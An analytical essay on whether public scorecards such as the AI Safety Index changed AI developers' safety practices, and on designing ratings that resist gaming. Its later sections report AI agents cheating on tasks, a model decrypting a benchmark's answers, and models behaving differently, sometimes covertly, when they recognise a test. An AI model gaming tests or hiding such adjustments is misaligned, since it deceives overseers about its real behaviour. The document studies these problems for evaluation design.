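Companies have changed even less on publishing system prompts, the standing instructions they give their chatbots. xAI published Grok's prompts after two scandals in 2025. An unauthorised change led Grok to censor political material in February, and another led it to make racially charged statements in May. xAI promised to keep the published prompts up to date, but when the institute collected its evidence in mid-2026, the last update was from December 2025. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta still published no prompts for their main models. A company could publish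 its prompts in an afternoon, although doing so might help competitors or people trying to get around its safeguards.

Safety frameworks improved more. xAI and Meta both got an F in this domain in December 2024. A year later the institute credited each with publishing a structured framework, though it considered xAI's narrow and Meta's main threshold too high. By July 2026 Z.ai had still not published the framework it promised in Seoul, although the institute had reminded it a year earlier.

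More companies also answered the survey. Anthropic and Google DeepMind answered for the December 2025 edition, and Meta joined them in July 2026. This is the best evidence that the index itself changed what companies do, because no law requires them to answer and no other organisation asked them to fill in that form. The answers gave outsiders some new information, but answering a survey does not make a model safer. Companies can also stop answering, as xAI did in 2026 after answering in 2025.

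Meta rose from sixth place to fourth as its score improved from 1.10 to 1.32, but it would have finished fourth even without the improvement. In December 2025 it was only 0.07 points behind xAI, which was then fourth, and the scores of both xAI and Z.ai later fell. Meta had expanded its framework, run more tests and answered the survey. Reviewers also noticed that its attitude to the risks of advanced AI had shifted after a change of leadership, and a new executive with different views could have made the same changes without caring about the grade.

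### More expensive practices

Companies did worse on some items that take more work than writing a document. In July 2025 the institute praised Anthropic for being the only company to run human uplift trials on biological risks. By December, Anthropic's latest round of testing did not include one, and by July 2026 no company had run one on its flagship model.

Anthropic supported a large laboratory study, but it has questioned the value of these trials because they take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. That difficulty is real and would exist even if nobody graded the company. Still, an indicator rewarding the trials was not enough to keep them going.

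Something similar happened with privacy. In July 2025 the institute praised Anthropic for not training its models on users' data. By December the company was training on users' conversations by default. Conversations are valuable training material, and Anthropic evidently valued them more than the grade.

Published safety research gives a mixed picture. The institute counted each company's papers relevant to extreme risks.

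| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 22 | 39 | 39 | 23 |

The total number of papers did not grow in 2025, the first full year after the index began. Anthropic's output nearly doubled, while the other three companies published less. Publication sped up in early 2026. xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had no papers on the list. Paper counts are a crude measure of research, but a company can't raise them just by rewriting a policy.

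### The weakened promises to pause

The most important change was a step backwards on promises to pause development. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that eight of the 12 published frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, included conditions for halting development. Meta, for example, promised to stop developing a model that reached its critical risk threshold if the company could not reduce the danger. By July 2026 the index's reviewers had concluded that all four companies had weakened or abandoned their promises.

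Some of this happened outside those seven months. OpenAI's framework, which dates from April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements depending on what competitors do. METR counted it among the eight frameworks with a condition for halting, so a framework can contain both such a condition and a way around it.

Anthropic's change attracted the most attention. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3, released on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, called version 3 the policy's most significant update yet.

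Anthropic (2026) said its danger thresholds had been much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But these tests could not show that the risk was high either, which made it difficult to persuade other companies or governments to act. Politicians had also become more interested in economic growth and competition than in safety.

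Anthropic also argued that a single company might be unable to put in place the safeguards for more capable models. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest standard of protection against theft was not currently achievable and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have redefined these safeguards to make them easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

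Company representatives also pointed to competition. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that, without regulation, no company could slow down alone.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also replaces a promise about Anthropic's actions with promises to disclose information. Anthropic promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and a list of safety goals. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic says it will publicly grade its own progress towards them.

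One reviewer for the index wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers objected that companies now felt free to relax their rules if competitors did not follow similar ones. If every company reserves this right, they can all lower their standards to match the least careful one.

Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends partly on what it had promised. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the policy had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself to pause. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, one critic recalled hearing from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Another said people had relied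 on the promise when making career decisions. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in such claims but had seen few specifics about who had promised what.

The critics' argument is stronger from an outsider's point of view. A reader of the old policy would reasonably have expected a pause, and few would have treated the company's right to revise the document as its most important part. But the exchange also shows that the promise was never very secure, so removing it probably changed Anthropic's likely behaviour less than the new wording suggests.

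The retreat had little visible effect on grades. Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from a C+ to a B− in the first edition after it dropped the commitment, because reviewers still considered its framework the most detailed. Meta's rose from a D+ to a C−, OpenAI's stayed at a C+, and Google DeepMind's fell from a C+ to a C. Reviewers criticised all four companies in their comments, but a company that cared only about its grade would have learned that a detailed framework could make up for a weaker commitment.

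### Other possible causes

Nearly every improvement has an explanation that does not involve a scorecard.

| Date | Event | What it may have changed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise safety frameworks in Seoul | Meta's and xAI's frameworks |
| February and May 2025 | Unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions | xAI's publication of its prompts |
| July 2025 | The EU's Code of Practice appears | Frameworks and whistleblowing policies |
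| August 2025 | A family sues OpenAI over a teenager's suicide | OpenAI's rules for young users |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | Frameworks and whistleblowing policies |
| December 2025 | New York enacts the RAISE Act | Frameworks |
| February 2026 | SpaceX confirms it has acquired xAI | Possibly xAI's failure to answer the survey |

SB 53 is the most serious rival explanation for changes in developers' conduct. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers. Meta told the institute in 2026 that it was developing a procedure for employees to report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 uses the same phrase, so Meta's lawyers were almost certainly working from the law, even though the company got credit for the procedure in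 the index.

The law explains Anthropic's decision to publish its whistleblowing policy less well, because SB 53 requires an internal channel but not publication. Google DeepMind still hasn't published its policy. The EU's code, which Anthropic signed, mentions publication on a company's website as one example of good practice. Campaigners were also asking companies to publish, and their post, *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, cited the index in support. The index may have influenced Anthropic directly, through the campaigners or not at all.

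Companies that the institute has never graded provide a rough comparison, much as companies missing from the first *Gender Shades* audit did for face analysis. By December 2025 seven of them had published safety frameworks without a grade from the institute: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and NVIDIA. SaferAI had also been rating frameworks, but it could score most of these only after they existed.

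In each of the last three editions, the institute advised two Chinese companies, Z.ai and DeepSeek, to publish a framework, and neither did. American companies received similar advice and also faced a new state law. This suggests that the law mattered more than the advice, but a Chinese developer may also care less about a grade from an American nonprofit.

A company may also have decided on a change before the institute recommends it. In July 2025 the institute told Anthropic to explain more clearly how each of its tests related to a particular risk. Anthropic does this in the risk reports it introduced in 2026, but it traces them to a similar report it wrote in May 2025, two months before the institute's advice.

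The December 2025 edition of the institute's scorecard urged OpenAI to do more to prevent suicides, and that month OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its description of intended behaviour. The lawsuit over the teenager's suicide, filed four months earlier, is a much more likely cause than a recommendation OpenAI had only just received.

Laws and scorecards are also partly connected. Revanur, one of the four reviewers who graded every edition, founded Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53. Anthropic says voluntary policies such as its own helped shape SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's code. If voluntary standards and the people who grade them help produce laws, crediting a change entirely to the law leaves out part of the explanation.

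Wang, Huang and colleagues' 2025 study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, gives some idea of how companies treat promises that nobody regularly scores. It rated 16 companies on commitments they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting models from theft was 17%. The scores were based on what companies had made public, so some may have kept promises without saying so. The researchers scored the companies only once, so the study can't show whether being scored made them keep more of their promises.

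### Who pays attention to the grades

The clearest claims that companies respond to the index come from the institute's own leader, Max Tegmark. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reports that Tegmark thought the industry had begun to take the index more seriously, as shown by the survey answers and Google's openness about its whistleblowing policy. In July 2026 Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that more than half of the companies had answered it.

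Tegmark talks to people at these companies and may well be right, but he also has an interest in the index appearing to work. The share of companies answering the survey fell from five of eight in the previous edition to five of nine in 2026.

Companies' own explanations offer little evidence that scorecards changed their conduct. Anthropic's account of its new policy reviews what had and hadn't worked since 2023. It credits the old policy with pushing Anthropic's staff to build better safeguards and encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, but it does not mention a scorecard. The omission is weak evidence that grades had no influence, since a company may not want to admit that an outside critic changed its mind.

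Mistral, which came last in July 2026, responded by telling Axios that the index penalised open models, even though businesses that download them can add whatever safety controls they need. This objection has some force for indicators that assume a developer controls how people use its models, but less for indicators such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, which Mistral could do however it releases its models.

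Journalists cover each edition, and campaigners have used the results, but it is much less clear whether investors, business customers or legislators act on them. Employees may be the most important audience, since developers compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about safety. A poor grade could help a safety team argue for more staff. Outsiders would rarely hear about such arguments, so the lack of public examples is weak evidence that they don't happen.

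AI Lab Watch probably had an even smaller audience, as Stein-Perlman expected, and according to the institute, the site has not been updated since September 2025. Researchers can still use a scorecard that is no longer updated, but companies have no reason to try to improve their scores on it, because those scores won't change.

The institute may have more influence on governments than on companies. It asks regulators which indicators would be useful to them, and when Tegmark discussed the December 2025 grades, he also called for an agency that would have to approve AI models before companies could sell them. Low grades help the institute argue for regulation more than high ones would, because it can cite them as evidence that companies are not improving voluntarily.

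### How well the three views fit

Developers' policies have grown more similar, which is consistent with the view that ratings remake a field. By December 2025, 12 companies had frameworks that shared many parts, such as danger thresholds and rules for protecting models from theft. Companies now also use similar language about whistleblowing and risk reports. But METR had proposed such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one more than a year before the first index, so the institute mostly graded companies against a model that already existed. xAI's decision to stop cooperating and accept an F is also hard to reconcile with this view, since few law schools in the middle of the U.S. News list would have felt able to do the same.

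At most, the index seems to have sped up a few disclosures that companies were already under pressure to make. Defenders of public scores can point to Anthropic's whistleblowing policy, the survey answers and Meta's higher score. They can also argue that companies would have weakened their promises sooner if nobody had been watching, which is possible, but nobody can observe how the companies would have behaved without the index. Their view also doesn't explain why the most safety-conscious developers gave up the promises that mattered most, or why preparations for superhuman AI remained so poor after four editions.

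Ratings may change how companies present themselves more than what they do. Companies took easy steps, such as publishing documents and answering questions, but did less of what is harder. Trials with human participants disappeared, and promises to pause became weaker. However, companies also left some easy steps undone, which fits this view less well. Google DeepMind could have improved its appearance by publishing the whistleblowing policy it had already described to the institute, and OpenAI could have published its system prompts.

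Concern for appearances also doesn't easily explain why Anthropic so openly gave up its commitment to pause. A company concerned mainly with appearances would have left the promise in place and hoped never to have to act on it. California's fines for breaking a framework made that riskier for all developers. But Anthropic says it meets such legal requirements partly through a separate compliance document, so fear of a fine may not be the whole explanation. Anthropic may have decided that it would lose less trust by dropping the promise now than by keeping it and later breaking it, as it had come to expect it would.

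## Which design choices make a rating harder to game

A nonprofit can make a good grade harder for a company to get without doing the work, though it can't do much about how badly the company wants one. Nearly every way of doing this takes something away from readers, usually the ability to compare or check results.

### Ranks, grades and bands

Ranks put pressure on every company, because even the leader can lose its place. But a company can also rise because its competitors fail, which helped Meta reach fourth place in the July 2026 AI Safety Index. Absolute grades avoid this problem, but a company with a respectable grade has little reason to improve.

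A rater can also combine a ranking with a minimum standard, so that the worst companies have a fixed goal and the best still have competitors to beat. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that FAR.AI published its ranking of models' safeguards alongside a minimum standard made up of defences that other developers already use.

Ranking companies by exact position is risky when their scores are close. Suppose a rater grades seven companies out of 100 and makes one mistake, scoring company B one point too low. The rater groups the scores into three bands, High (70 and above), Middle (55 to just under 70) and Low (below 55).

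| Company | True score | True rank | Published score | Published rank | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78.0 | 1 | 78.0 | 1 | High |
| B | 64.6 | 2 | 63.6 | 6 | Middle |
| C | 64.3 | 3 | 64.3 | 2 | Middle |
| D | 64.1 | 4 | 64.1 | 3 | Middle |
| E | 63.9 | 5 | 63.9 | 4 | Middle |
| F | 63.7 | 6 | 63.7 | 5 | Middle |
| G | 49.0 | 7 | 49.0 | 7 | Low |

When B loses a point, it falls four places and four other companies rise without having done anything, but no company changes band. B therefore has good reason to spend money on winning back the point, perhaps by polishing its documents, if the rater publishes ranks, but would gain nothing from it if the rater publishes only bands.

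But the same mistake would drop a company on 55.5 to Low. If scores are spread evenly across a band w points wide, a one-point error in a given direction has a 1/w chance of moving a company into another band. That chance is 1 in 15 for the Middle band here and 1 in 5 for a five-point band. Wider bands reduce this risk but hide larger changes in score. A company that improved from 56 to 69 would get no credit, while one on 69.5 could move up a band after a trivial change.

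Placing the boundaries between tiers where few companies score helps make a rating harder to game. U.S. News did the opposite when it drew its boundaries through the crowded middle of the list. Arena avoids fixed boundaries by treating models as tied when their margins of error overlap.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026, with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. A reader therefore can't tell whether it really cheats less than a model that scored 6%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%, is clearly worse than both. Grouping models into a few broad bands would keep most of what these figures reliably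 show.

### Several raters and changing indicators

A company can tune itself to one formula more easily than to several. Its rank also depends on the test. In Gray Swan's results, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models cheated least, but Google's newest models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads. With enough lists, almost every company can find one on which it does well and quote only that one. Several raters also help less if they share evidence, as the AI Safety Index and SaferAI do for safety frameworks.

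Keeping the same indicators from year to year lets readers see whether companies have improved, but it also gives companies time to learn the easiest way to score on each one. Changing the indicators disrupts that comparison, as happened with the U.S. News formula and the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

A rater that changes its indicators can make scores easier to compare across years by scoring companies on both the old and new sets in the year of the change. If the average is 50 on the old indicators and 42 on the new ones, readers can tell that an average of 45 the following year is probably an improvement. This doubles part of the work, which may be why raters with small staffs don't do it.

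Rewording the questions in an AI test is easy but may not make it harder to game. *CleanScore* (2026) cites a 2025 study that tried 20 ways of updating benchmarks on ten models. None of the methods that preserved the questions' meaning gave significantly better protection than the original across all the benchmarks. New questions work better at first, but *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that they soon end up in training data too after publication.

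Indicators of company conduct, unlike test questions, need to be disclosed in advance, because a company has to know what raters want before it can do it. The Future of Life Institute could hardly have asked companies to publish their whistleblowing policies while keeping the indicator secret. Advance knowledge of a test question spoils the test, but a company that learns of this indicator in advance and publishes its policy has done what the institute wanted.

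### What private test questions protect

Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private to keep them out of training data, so models can't memorise the answers and developers can't practise on the exact questions. But outsiders also can't judge whether the questions are fair, the scoring is right or the mix of questions happens to suit one company's models. Gray Swan publishes its methods, detailed results and a log of changes, and invites people to report errors, but they can't find errors in questions they haven't read.

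Mistakes in a test set can change a ranking. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) describes a corrected version of a popular set of school mathematics problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original set, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected one. Other researchers were able to correct the set because it was public.

Keeping a test private also protects it less than one might expect. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) lists five ways a model can get an answer without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

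| How the model gets the answer | What prevents it |
|---|---|
| The question was in its training data | Keeping the test private |
| The document behind the question was in its training data | Checking sources, or asking questions that combine several |
| Its training data includes news of how a predicted event turned out | Asking about things still undecided when training ended |
| The question is new but follows a familiar pattern | Changing names, numbers and irrelevant details |
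| It finds the answer during the test | Isolating the model and reading the record of what it did |

A model that has read published case reports, for example, may still know the answers to a private medical test written from them. The last route has become more important as models have learned to use software tools. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* described cases in which a model recognised a published test of web research and decrypted its answers.

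A test can be partly open. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, keeps its live questions private but publishes its methods, its results and 10 to 20 unused grammar questions per language. Readers can see what kind of questions the test uses, but not whether the live ones are equally good.

Cruz and Aji go further and propose an exam modelled on the mathematics olympiads. Developers would submit a final version of their model before anyone outside the organising committee had seen the problems. The organisers would publish a fingerprint of the encrypted exam, a short code that would no longer match if somebody altered the file. After scoring the models, they would release everything. Outsiders could then check the questions, and a developer could not test 27 variants and publish the best.

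But each exam would work only once, so organisers would need a steady supply of good problems, and results from different years would be hard to compare. The plan also suits mathematics better than some of Gray Swan's tests, which cover chemical and biological weapons, because publishing those questions and answers could be dangerous. An independent auditor who reads them in confidence would be a better check.

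### Who checks the evidence and who pays

Gray Swan runs its own tests, so a developer can't misreport the results as it could its answers to a questionnaire. But a test of a model can't show whether its developer protects whistleblowers or gives its safety team enough staff. To verify those things, someone has to inspect the company itself.

An auditor need not check everything. Suppose a company makes 40 claims, five of them false, and an auditor picks eight at random to verify. The chance that all eight are true is

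(35/40) × (34/39) × … × (28/33) ≈ 0.31

so by checking a fifth of the claims the auditor has a 69% chance of catching at least one falsehood. This works only if the company can't predict which claims the auditor will pick and has to hand over the evidence. A nonprofit can only ask for it. A law could require it, so raters have reason to watch how California implements SB 53. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect the state's choices to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

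Published test results often lack details that a checker would need. Angulo and colleagues had two people review 41 documents. About half came from organisations such as AI developers, and the rest were research papers. Only 13% of the documents reported how much effort the testers had put into getting the model to perform its best, and none addressed all five routes in the table. The reviewers often disagreed about which questions applied to a document, so these figures are rough.

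Independent testing costs money, and the companies being tested are often the most willing to pay for it. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but Faisal reports that it also sells private tests to developers. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises safety training for models as well. Gray Swan names Anthropic and OpenAI as users of its platform, and the seven models that cheated least in its public test all came from those two companies.

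Favouritism may not explain that pattern. Companies that buy a lot of safety testing probably care more about safety in other ways. They may also learn from private tests what the public ones measure, which would give them an advantage even if Gray Swan treated every company alike. Gray Swan also published a very poor result for one of Nvidia's models while working with Nvidia on 12 new benchmarks, which is some evidence against favouritism. But as long as the questions are private, outsiders can't rerun the test to settle the matter.

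The Future of Life Institute runs on donations, so it doesn't depend on selling tests to the companies it grades, but it has political aims of its own. What matters most is probably whether the payer can take its money elsewhere after a bad result. A compulsory fee on all large developers, paid to a body that chose the testers, would remove that threat but would give developers a reason to lobby the body.

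### When the model recognises the test

A law school can lie about how many of its graduates passed the bar exam, but passing the exam is itself a real outcome. A safety test is useful only for predicting how a model will behave with real users. If the model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it, the published result will be misleading even if the tester is honest and the scoring is flawless. Campbell raised the same concern in 1957 about people answering questionnaires.

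Models now often recognise when they are being tested. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum post, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 10 to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3% for earlier models. In Apollo Research's safety testing, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without many more experiments. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones within a few months.

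It is less clear how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. In one small experiment, peralice (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026) gave Anthropic's models a task on which they tended to cheat. Adding a sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. Cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. These results come from a single task, and peralice describes them as very tentative. Another 2026 study, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that models' behaviour changed little when they said they were being tested.

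Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look better, either. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for models that most often misunderstood what a test was for. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing the test's purpose did, and true and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The sentence in peralice's experiment described what the benchmark measured, which may explain why it had such a large effect.

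A safety ranking can therefore overrate one model and underrate another, and the rater may not know which is which. Anthropic's automated audit judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the choices better or worse.

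One remedy is to make tests more like real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes testing a new model on past conversations with real users, after removing details that identify them. But OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get such conversations, because they are private. A rater who wants the most realistic evidence may therefore have to trust the developer's account of it.

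Raters without this access could run the same task with and without a sign that it is a test, as peralice did, and publish both results. If the results differed greatly, readers would have reason to distrust the better one.

### Why a fix need not be perfect

If raters published that difference, developers could game it by training models to ignore obvious signs of a test while still reacting to subtle ones. If raters instead marked models down for mentioning tests, developers could train the models not to mention them. According to the forum post on evaluation awareness, Anthropic has already found a model that recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without showing this in its written reasoning.

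Sceptics can object that companies will find a way around every design choice. Companies will do just enough to reach a higher band, study the sample questions and hire the auditor's former staff. If Campbell was right, this will continue for as long as the score matters.

But a rating can work without being impossible to game. Suppose real improvement costs a company H, faking it costs G, and a company caught faking loses L. If the chance of being caught is p, faking costs G + pL on average, so a company that cares only about cost will do the real work when

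G + pL > H

If it costs a company 10 to meet an indicator honestly and 1 to game it, a 69% chance of being caught is enough to deter gaming when the company would lose just over 13 if caught. With a 10% chance, the loss has to be more than 90. Private questions make gaming more expensive, and random checks make it more likely to be caught. A rater can also make it cheaper to meet the indicator honestly, for example by publishing a good whistleblowing policy that companies can copy. None of this helps with safety work that no indicator reflects, or with a company that doesn't mind being caught.

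The face analysis companies in *Gender Shades* seem to have faced roughly these incentives. They didn't have the test photographs, so their most reliable way to do better was to build a more accurate program.
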